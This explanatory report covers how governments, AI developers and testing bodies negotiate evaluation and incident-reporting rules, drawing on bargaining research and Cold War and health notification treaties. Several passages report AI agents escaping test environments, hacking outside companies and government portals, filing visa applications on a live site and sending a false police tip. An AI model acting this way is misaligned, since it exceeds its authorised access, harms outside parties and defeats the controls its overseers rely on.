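# How states, companies and institutions negotiate AI evaluation and incident-reporting rules

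## Who negotiates, over what, and in what form

On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for safety promises the companies had signed in September. CNA reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. An external auditor checks whether a developer's safety controls work as the developer says.

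Evaluation and incident reporting are two of the main ways people outside an AI company can learn what its models do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. An incident report is a notice to an authority or another party that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or acted without authorization. Since 2023, governments, testing bodies, international organizations and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have negotiated rules for both. They argue mostly about who may run the tests, who must be told of a failure and how soon, and what happens to a company that doesn't report one, and seldom about whether tests and reports are worth having.

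These arguments gained concrete examples in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of test environments and into outside companies' computers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. But according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, the public learned of the incidents only through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by the AI firms and the hacked companies.

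### The parties and their interests

Governments want to know early what a new model can do, and most also want their own companies to lead, but they balance these aims differently. In 2026 the US federal government emphasized cybersecurity and national security and relied on voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). A June 2026 executive order directed the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified procedure for measuring models' hacking abilities, The Washington Times (2026) noted. California's 2025 law, SB 53, gave more weight to informing the public.

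Governments also bargain with one another. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reports that one federal agency must consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. Countries with no leading developers have the least bargaining power. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

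Frontier developers have an interest in short tests, a single set of rules, and seeing their competitors carry the same load, but they do not form a bloc. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed founding a standards body, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Meta prefers that each company answer for its own products. OpenAI holds that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss Joint AI Safety Standards* (2026).

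The division matters because the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find an industry consensus before it would get involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Waiting for consensus gives the most reluctant company something close to a veto.

Smaller developers worry about fixed costs, since a reporting office costs about as much to run for one model as for ten. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall a model after release or see most of what people do with it. A duty to report incidents may therefore require information they don't have.

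California's SB 53 sets thresholds that most smaller companies fall below. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislators acknowledged in the same text that smaller companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

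Government testing institutes want a mandate, staff and early access. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It had no role in the June order, and some members of the group planning the companies' standards body think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The case for strengthening it rests on an incentive that all developers share. They may have good reasons for raising alarms about their models, but they also profit from advertising how capable those models are. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* concluded that the government needs the capacity to check.

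Independent evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, need access that only the developer can grant, and the developer often pays them too. The National Law Review observes that an evaluator hired and paid by the company is in a different position from one appointed by a public body, though the company's evaluator may still do a meaningful review. An early draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits but postponed them until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow to meet demand, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The six companies at the December meeting gave themselves until the end of 2026.

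International bodies have less bargaining power. The United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development can convene governments and propose common definitions, but neither can order a company to give testers access to its models. The European Union is the exception because its AI Office administers a law that binds companies directly.

### What each form of agreement can compel

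A treaty binds the states that ratify it and normally reaches companies only when those states pass their own laws. A statute applies to companies directly. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But a statute applies only to what its definitions cover. Fischer and Presta judge that none of the agent breakouts up to the end of November 2026 had clearly met the definition used by California, New York and Illinois, which differs only in details among the three states.

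Because an executive order commands federal agencies, the June order directs them to build tests but only asks companies to submit their most powerful models, up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). How voluntary this request is remains in dispute. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thinks the order does almost nothing because companies may decline. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who considers the voluntarism a fiction and expects officials to use the order to gain control over developers. Both could be right about different companies, since a developer that sells to the government has more reason to agree than one that does not.

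A code of practice spells out how a company can meet a general duty in a statute. Signing the code is optional, but the duty applies whether or not a company signs. Official guidance is weaker. The European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance is not binding.

A contract can give an evaluator model access that SB 53 does not provide, and give the developer a promise of secrecy in return. It binds those who sign it, but outsiders usually cannot enforce its terms and may never see them.

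The least binding form is the voluntary commitment, a public pledge that creates no legal duty of its own. One example is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but The National Law Review found that it included no penalties, no supervising agency and no duty to publish audit results.

A statute can give legal force to a weaker document, so the forms are less separate than this ranking suggests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. It also allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document instead, but if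 it falls short, it breaks California law, even if the document is optional at the federal level.

### Seven items that recur

Whatever form the parties choose, they have to settle, or agree to postpone, much the same list of questions.

- Contact point: who receives the report. In California it is the Office of Emergency Services, which must also set up a mechanism for reports from the public.
- Trigger: the condition that makes a duty to test, report or act apply. Under SB 53 a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury.
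- Reporting clock: the time allowed between an incident, or its discovery, and the report. California allows 15 days and New York's RAISE Act 72 hours, a difference that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure.
- Evaluator access: what a tester may see, and for how long. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access on the level of an employee, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).
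- Choice of evaluator: who picks the tester and who is qualified. The White House accord calls for an independent auditor without saying what independence requires.
- Publication: what the public learns. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will instead publish anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.
- Consequences of a breach: what a company risks by ignoring the rule. SB 53 carries civil penalties. When the White House task force told developers in October 2026 to report incidents, it warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", a phrase quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but it named no penalty.

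The reporting trigger deserves more attention than it usually gets, because every other item depends on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, and California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. The length of the reporting deadline, whether 15 days or 72 hours, therefore made no difference in that case.

Federal guidance of October 2026 defines an incident far more broadly than the binding laws do, but following it is voluntary. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance counts any significant uninstructed action by which an agent compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. It also covers near misses.

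When a reporting deadline starts running matters as much as how long it is. California counts from the discovery of an incident. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which may leave time to investigate before the 72 hours begin. Neither rule helps if nobody notices the incident. Anthropic, for example, did not detect until late September that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026.

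### Why testing and reporting raise different problems

A developer that submits to an evaluation gives testers valuable information about what an unreleased model can do. To test it well, they may also need to see how its safeguards work, which the developer regards as a trade secret. Testing also takes time, and a competitor that skips a voluntary review can release its model sooner, so there is much bargaining over the length of the review. An earlier version of the June order provided for 90 days, and the signed version for 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) cites Politico as calling the change a victory for the industry. A shorter review favours testers who are already well staffed and prepared, so the companies' doubts about CAISI's resources and their preference for quick reviews reinforce each other.

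The government can tell whether a test took place, but the developer may be the only party that knows an incident happened, and it has several reasons to stay silent. The most obvious is embarrassment. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Security is a more legitimate reason, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped can help an attacker repeat the method. For that reason, SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and requires officials to weigh the risks to cybersecurity and trade secrets before passing them on.

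Liability is harder to assess. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access. Hoefer warns that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against the company, because it records which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time. These views are compatible because an agent's first break-in may not count as anyone's crime, but after reporting it, the company will struggle to claim that a second was unexpected, so its legal exposure grows with each honest report.

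GovAI's brief proposes trying out safe harbors, which give legal protection to developers who report incidents early and candidly. One objection is that a careless company could gain immunity by reporting its own failures. Much would depend on whether the protection covered only the use of the report as evidence or also the conduct it describes, a difference that would matter a great deal to a victim of the incident. Evaluation has no close equivalent to this problem, because a bad test result before release gives the developer a chance to fix the model, whereas an incident report describes something that has already happened, sometimes to people outside the company.

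### Calendar deadlines and events

One kind of pressure that pushes parties to agree on a text is a calendar deadline, such as a summit or the date a law takes effect. Everyone knows the date in advance and can prepare for it or stall until it comes. Bargainers often settle just before such a date, for reasons the next section explains. New York's RAISE Act was finalized under this kind of pressure. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then reached a compromise with its sponsor. Lawmakers introduced the agreed changes one day before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which had been one of the most contentious points in the talks.

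Unexpected events, such as accidents or model releases, change what the parties believe about the risk. Mitchell reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that White House officials drafted the June order because of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which could find major software vulnerabilities. In October, news that an Anthropic model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website prompted the task force's first action, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The federal guidance on incidents followed within days.

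An event can prompt action quickly, but it does not determine how strong the result will be. Trump postponed the order that Mythos had prompted, then signed a weaker version. The visa applications led to a set of voluntary practices and an instruction with no stated penalty. A scheduled deadline does not guarantee a text either. The Commerce Department was due to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws, but by late April 2026 Axios was listing it among the administration's missed deadlines.

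## Why bargainers settle at deadlines and what they leave out

Bargainers tend to settle shortly before time runs out, a pattern called the deadline effect. Unions and employers often sign just before the old contract expires. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which the parties settled 70% of the cases in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Court cases do not show why this happens, because legal bills and new evidence also pile up as the trial approaches.

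### The effect in the laboratory

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published the best-known experiments on last-minute agreements in 1988. The experiments were part of a series Roth had begun in the 1970s, in which two players communicate freely and try to divide a number of points. A point may be worth more money to one player than to the other, and both get nothing if they fail to agree in time. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2018) reviews this research and notes that the large majority of agreements in the 1988 experiments came just before the deadline, which the players knew in advance. Roth and his colleagues changed many features of the bargaining over the years, and the rush at the end varied much less than the terms of the deals.

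In the earlier studies of the series, 10% to 20% of the trials ended with no deal. In theory, every trial should have ended in one, since almost any split is better than nothing. Many of the failures came from a clash between two splits that both looked fair, one giving the players equal points and the other equal money. Each player tended to favor whichever split paid them more. A similar clash arises over AI rules when one developer wants the same duties for everyone and another wants duties that grow with a company's revenue.

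In 2014 and 2015, an experiment with 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey varied how long pairs had to negotiate. Each pair played department heads dividing a salary budget. The student who had done better on a quiz had received two thirds of the old budget and could appeal to that precedent, while the other could argue for an even split. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5% with ten minutes to talk, 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds. The 90-second pairs still had time to exchange about five proposals on average, and their opening demands were no further apart than those of the ten-minute pairs.

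Among the pairs that agreed, 73% of those with 90 seconds settled in the last tenth of their time, compared with 41% of those with ten minutes. The winner's share was about 60% in both groups. The shorter time limit therefore greatly affected whether the students agreed but barely affected the terms.

Gneezy and colleagues tested whether a deadline can also change who gets what. In their game, a proposer offered a responder some of 25 tokens, each worth five US cents. The responder could refuse and wait for more, and every new offer had to be higher than the last. Without a time limit, a purely selfish responder should keep refusing until the offer leaves the proposer only one token, because the proposer still prefers one token to none. A time limit shifts the advantage to the proposer, who can wait until the last second and offer a single token, leaving the responder no time to ask for more.

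The players moved in the predicted direction, but not nearly as far. Responders accepted 13.3 tokens on average without a limit, 11.5 with a three-minute limit and 10.5 with a one-minute limit. When the proposer could turn to a second responder after failing with the first, a three-minute limit brought the average down to 8.5. More games also left both players with nothing. The published counts imply a rate of about 13% without a limit, 20% at three minutes and 22% at one. Making the last offer is an advantage, but a proposer who exploits it fully would take a serious risk.

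All these players were strangers dividing one small sum of money. Governments and developers meet repeatedly and bargain over several items at once, so unlike the players, they can agree on the easy items and leave out the rest.

### Why they wait

Economists disagree about why bargainers delay when they could have signed the same deal earlier. One possible reason is the advantage of making the last offer. Another is private information, since a company that claims it can do without an agreement may be able to prove this convincingly only by holding out. *Optimism deadline effect and stochastic deadlines* attributes the delay to optimism about bargaining power. Each side expects to do better later, so neither gives way until a firm deadline means they can't wait any longer.

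Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, attributes delay to absentmindedness. A bargainer who has lost track of time may reasonably refuse an offer without knowing that it is the last. This seems the least likely explanation for governments, which have calendars and large staffs to keep track of time. The model does fit governments in one respect, because its bargainers must choose between two courses of action and cannot pay each other to accept the less popular one.

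In the optimism model, the deadline effect disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers in very quick succession. Nobody knows when the next serious AI incident will come, so parties who fear one should have less reason to stall than parties preparing for a summit with a fixed date. But drafts of a statute or code go back and forth over weeks, much more slowly than the result requires, so some stalling is likely in both cases.

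Extending a deadline may help or hurt. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) shows that a deadline can lead to stalling, in which the parties stop making concessions for a while and resume at the end, or to deadlock, in which they stop for good. An extension harms stalling parties because it only lengthens the wait, but it benefits deadlocked ones. The two situations may look the same to an outsider until the last day, so a summit host or legislative leader deciding on an extension is partly guessing.

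In the model in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015), bargaining power shifts toward the player who can influence the deadline. A government that schedules the signing ceremony has some of this power, as does a developer that chooses the release date of the AI model in question.

### What haste does to an agreement

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of many experiments, most of which showed more concessions and cooperation under time pressure. The pressure affected strategy more in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and less when the opponent was inflexible. *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations* (Carnevale and Lawler, 1986) found that high time pressure led to failed negotiations and poor deals only when the negotiators took an individualistic approach.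 This may help explain the many failed negotiations at Bilkent, where each student earned only his or her own share.

Peace talks resemble the negotiations over AI more closely, because they involve many issues and divided parties. In *Time to Agree*, Pinfari (2011) compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts after the Cold War. He used fuzzy-set logic, scoring how far each case fit categories such as "high time pressure" and then looking for combinations of conditions that accompanied success. Time pressure sometimes accompanied broad agreements, so the results do not support a simple link between haste and narrow ones. But durable settlements appeared only where time pressure was low or absent.

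Pinfari's case studies suggest that low time pressure helped in some conflicts by giving rebel factions time to agree among themselves before the official talks. In proximity talks, such as those at Dayton in 1995, mediators keep the parties near each other and carry proposals between them. Pressure worked in these talks only when mediators aimed it at a narrow deadlock. The comparison cannot show that tight deadlines make settlements fragile, since mediators may set them in the most dangerous conflicts, where any settlement would be fragile. If the pattern carries over to AI rules, a deadline is a good way to settle one disputed number, such as the hours allowed for reporting an incident, but a poor way to design a whole system of audits.

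### Deals that must also pass at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. At one level, negotiators for different countries work out a tentative agreement, and at the other, each has to get it approved at home. Approval may be a formal vote in parliament or just the willingness of ministries, companies and voters to go along.

Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator who can plausibly claim that the legislature would reject further concessions may get better terms than one without that constraint. This gives both sides a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, and if both are convincing enough, they may miss a deal that would have won approval on both sides.

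An agreement that needs approval at home can also fail without bad faith, because a leader may sign sincerely and then lose the vote. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. The other side may not be able to tell which has happened, and either may make it less willing to sign next time.

Talks abroad can also change what is possible at home. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil price rise to the world level. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it adopted until the international bargain strengthened its position. An official who favors mandatory incident reporting but cannot get it past colleagues could hope for the same help from a foreign partner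 who asks for it.

Who leads a government may also matter. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines the old idea that hawks can get arms control agreements approved more easily than doves because their supporters trust them not to concede too much. By the same reasoning, if an administration known for disliking regulation wanted a safety rule, it might find it easier to persuade its followers to accept one.

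The two-level scheme has its critics. In its basic form, Putnam's negotiator has no aims of his own and wants only a deal that people at home will accept. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used new archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge the theory. Even so, the scheme is useful for AI rules, where the second level is often inside an industry. A chief executive answers to a board, investors and staff. When a government asks several developers for a joint position before it will act, as the White House did with the proposed standards body, the companies must finish negotiating among themselves before they can negotiate with the government.

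### Terms that bind for longer

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states' expectation of dealing with each other for a long time can both help and hinder cooperation. Older theories held that it makes cooperation more likely. In Fearon's account, states first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then they have to keep it. He models the second phase as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any single round, though both do better if neither cheats. A long future makes the deal easier to enforce because a cheater has more to lose, but it also gives each side more reason to fight over the terms.

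Suppose two governments can share a benefit worth 10 a year for two years, on terms that give one of them 6 a year and the other 4. A government that accepts the worse terms at once gets 8 in total. If it refuses for a year and then wins the better terms, it gets only 6, so it has no reason to hold out.

Now suppose the opportunity lasts ten years. Accepting the worse terms at once brings 40. A year of refusal followed by victory brings 54, and a year of refusal followed by defeat brings 36. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of winning is better than two in nine. Both governments can make this calculation, and if each expects to outlast the other, both will wait.

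But the longer period discourages cheating. Suppose the government on the worse terms could gain a one-time 5 by secretly breaking the agreement in its first year, and the agreement would then collapse. If the agreement had one more year to run, the government would cheat, because it would lose only 4 in later benefits. If nine years remained, it would lose 36 and so would comply.

Fearon finds signs of this mechanism in trade and arms control negotiations, where costly standoffs are common even between states that both want a deal. His argument suggests that how easily parties sign an agreement is a poor measure of its success. Developers may sign a voluntary commitment quickly because they can easily abandon it, yet resist the same words in a statute for years. A review clause, which obliges the parties to reopen the terms after a fixed period, lowers the stakes of the first round, but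 it also gives companies less reason to spend money complying with a rule that may soon change.

### Vague and unfinished texts

A text can leave a question open by using words that the two sides read differently, or by naming the question and assigning it to a later text, body or meeting. A question assigned this way is a deferred item. The phrase "without undue delay" is vague about time but can take effect without further negotiation. A clear promise to set a deadline next year makes the deadline a deferred item.

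Some vagueness is unavoidable. Nobody can list every way in which an AI agent might cause harm, and a broad phrase may still fit systems built later. Drafters may also lack the time to be precise, particularly if they spent most of it waiting for the other side to give way. But parties often choose vagueness even when they could be precise, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. The classic case is United Nations Security Council Resolution 242, which in 1967 called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the English text has no "the" before "territories", one side could read it as some of the territories and the other as all of them.

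Putnam's two-level account explains much of the appeal of ambiguous wording. If two parties' win-sets (the deals each could get approved at home) do not overlap, a phrase with two meanings may let each leader present an acceptable deal. On Fearon's argument, parties have less to gain from holding out over terms they can reinterpret later, because those terms bind them less firmly. Ambiguity also suits parties who each expect to be stronger next year, since both will be happy to postpone the dispute.

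Asking for precision can also be embarrassing. A developer that insists on an exact penalty for late reports can make others suspect that it expects to be late, and a government that insists on one may seem to accuse its partner before anything has gone wrong.

Critics of constructive ambiguity object that it moves a dispute to a time and place where the public is no longer watching. Whoever interprets the text then makes the real decision. In AI regulation this will often favor the developer, which knows more about its own systems than the regulator does and usually acts first. Vague duties are also hard to enforce, because a regulator cannot prove a breach of a rule whose meaning is in dispute. A deferred item also loses the deadline that made the parties compromise on everything else, unless the text sets a new one for it.

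Both the critics and the defenders can cite the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. It committed the parties to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. It did not clearly state whether Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army, could enter government before the IRA gave up its weapons, and unionists and republicans read it differently. The dispute delayed the new government until December 1999 and led to its suspension weeks later, and the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. The critics can point to those years of crisis. The defenders reply that a clear answer in 1998 would have driven one side out of the talks, and that the agreement should be compared with no agreement at all.

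This defense is weaker when the parties could have agreed on something smaller but clear, or when an ambiguous text relieves the pressure that might have produced a better one. For example, a government that has just announced a safety agreement will find it hard to tell its legislature that the problem still needs a law.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a government, a developer and a state legislature are negotiating over three items. Item A creates a contact point and requires the developer to notify it of incidents. Item B requires the incident reports to be published. Item C replaces the state's law with a federal one. If the talks fail, each party gets 0, its no-agreement outcome, and it rejects any deal that would give it less.

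Item A is worth 3 to the government, 3 to the developer and 1 to the legislature. Item B is worth 4 to the government, -5 to the developer and 2 to the legislature. Item C is worth -1 to the government, 4 to the developer and -6 to the legislature. A package's value to each party is the sum of its items' values to that party.

| Package | Government | Developer | Legislature | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
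| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | Nobody |
| B | 4 | -5 | 2 | Developer |
| C | -1 | 4 | -6 | Government and legislature |
| A+B | 7 | -2 | 3 | Developer |
| A+C | 2 | 7 | -5 | Legislature |
| B+C | 3 | -1 | -4 | Developer and legislature |
| A+B+C | 6 | 2 | -3 | Legislature |

Item A alone is the only package that all three parties accept. They would probably sign it and refer publication and federal law to a working group. A reader of the signed text might conclude that nobody cared much about publication, although the government values it more than any other item.

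Then one of the developer's agents breaks into a hospital's computers. Customers and investors grow nervous, so ending the talks without an agreement would now hurt the developer, and its no-agreement outcome falls from 0 to -3. Item A remains acceptable to everyone, and A+B is now acceptable too, because -2 is better for the developer than -3. The other packages still fail. Item B alone would leave the developer at -5, which is worse than -3, and the legislature still refuses every package that contains item C.

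The developer still opposes publication, preferring A, which gives it 3, to A+B, which gives it -2. The government and the legislature both prefer A+B, so the result depends on who makes the last offer before the deadline. If the government offers A+B with no time left for a reply, the developer does best to sign. If the developer makes the last offer and proposes A alone, the other two do best to accept, because they still gain something. The experiment by Gneezy and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since people sometimes refuse offers as lopsided as A+B, which would leave the government 7 better off than no deal and the developer only 1 better off.

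Suppose the government succeeds. A year later, public attention has moved on and the developer's no-agreement outcome is back at 0. A+B still leaves it 2 a year worse off than no agreement would. If it can leave without penalty, it will, or perhaps it will keep the notices and quietly stop publishing. The government can prevent this by penalizing withdrawal by more than 2 a year, for instance through statutory fines.

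But Fearon's argument applies here. If the figures are yearly values, the agreement binds for four years and the pressure from the incident lasts for one, the developer loses 3 in total by refusing and 8 by signing A+B. It will therefore refuse a binding deal that it would have signed as a voluntary pledge, unless it expects the pressure to last for almost three of the four years.

The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that each item is all or nothing. If the parties could agree on half of item B at half its value to each of them, A plus half of B would give them 5, 0.5 and 2, and all three would accept it without any incident. California chose a compromise of this sort when it opted for anonymized yearly summaries instead of publishing the reports. The example also rules out payments. A government contract worth 3 to the developer, and costing the government 3, would make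 A+B worth 4, 1 and 3, which all three would also accept without an incident.

Other assumptions matter more than they seem to. All three parties know each other's figures, so nobody can bluff. The values of the items add up, although a contact point may be worth more if the public can see what it receives. There is only one developer, with no competitor that might stay outside the agreement and release its models sooner. The incident changes only the developer's position, but voters might also blame the government for having no rules.

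Finally, the legislature has a veto. If the government and the developer could settle without it, two more packages would become possible even before the incident. A+C would give the government 2 and the developer 7, and A+B+C would give them 6 and 2. The government would then have a reason to offer the developer a single federal law in exchange for publication, and the legislature would be left with -3.

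## Warning and notification agreements after earlier crises

In the invented example, a break-in at a hospital led everyone to accept a second item. Real crises have also led governments to accept more, but usually only something like item A, a contact point and a duty (or at least a means) to warn it. Five such agreements took between 153 days and more than five years.

| Starting event | Text | Days between | Main omission |
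|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | US-Soviet hotline, 20 June 1963 | 235 | When to use it |
| US proposal for talks on naval incidents, March 1968 | Incidents at Sea agreement, 25 May 1972 | About 1,500 | Minimum distances |
| Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | Early Notification Convention, 26 September 1986 | 153 | Weapons accidents |
| Global alert on SARS, 12 March 2003 | International Health Regulations, 23 May 2005 | 803 | Sharing of virus samples |
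| Emergency declaration on COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 20 May 2025 | 1,937 | Terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines |

The differences in negotiating time depend more on what the agreements require than on how many parties sign, since a promise to pass on news restricts a country less than a limit on how its warships move or another country's claim on its vaccines. Two navies needed about ten times as long to agree on conduct at sea as dozens of governments needed to agree on reporting nuclear accidents. All five crises led to a text, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to none.

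### The hotline, 1963

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while their leaders exchanged letters that could take hours to arrive. Both governments had already proposed a faster link. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States included one in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added one to its own draft in July. But the Soviet Union offered the link only as part of a sweeping disarmament program.

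In a December 1962 working paper, the United States proposed several measures against accidental war, which could be adopted together or one at a time. US and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline memorandum 190 days later. The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis seems to have made both governments willing to settle a small item without waiting for agreement on the large ones.

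Most of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, is about equipment. It required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian. Each side gave the other four sets of telegraph terminals with a year's supply of spare parts, and the tapes for encoding messages went through the embassies.

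The memorandum reserves the link for a "time of emergency" but does not define one. The American side left the term undefined deliberately. Its working paper had said that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. Because the memorandum does not oblige a leader to send a warning, neither side could break the agreement by staying silent, so the vague term did little harm.

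The United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again during the 1973 war. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits and in 1984 to add fax machines.

### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft made threatening passes over ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The first round took place in October 1971, the same week the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow the following May. The second round began on 17 May 1972, and the navies' representatives signed the agreement eight days later, during the summit.

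The summit deadline seems to have sped up the agreement, but it was not the only cause. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the quick agreement, reached in two nine-day sessions, to practical talks between naval staffs who worked away from political attention. Both navies had crews at risk, so they had a reason to agree that did not depend on relations between their governments.

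The agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires ships watching another vessel to keep a safe distance. Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés, the officers each side posts to the other's capital, pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to review those incidents.

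The agreement does not say how many meters a safe distance is. The Soviet side wanted fixed distances and the US Navy opposed them, according to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The Soviets gave way on the promise that the parties could return to the question. In 2016, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances. The agreement also did not initially protect nonmilitary ships, but the two sides had no comparable dispute over this, and the first meeting of the agreement's consultative committee led to a protocol in May 1973 that extended protection to them.

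The yearly review proved useful when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly violating the agreement around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the review due in May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets could treat postponement as a breach, and that the review existed to handle such complaints. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the adviser prevailed and the delegation went to Moscow, though it declined the usual lavish outings.

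US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review under the Incidents at Sea Agreement and it stopped. He added that the US Navy had changed how it approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. In 1985 he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This is one participant's account, and the two navies may also have grown more careful for other reasons. The agreement did not end the problem permanently. Russian attack aircraft flew low over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea in 2016.

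### Nuclear accidents, 1986

Soviet authorities did not publicly admit the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until the evening of 28 April 1986, two days after it happened and hours after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention required the consent of only three states, which allowed it to enter into force quickly, on 27 October 1986.

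The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires notification when an accident causes, or may cause, an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that the release may affect. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly add what it knows about the cause, the weather and the likely path of the radiation. Every member must name a contact point that is available around the clock.

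The convention requires members to report "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours or days. The government with the most reason to play down an accident makes the first judgment about whether it must be reported, and there is no penalty for reporting late. Members can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but any member can opt out of that procedure when it joins.

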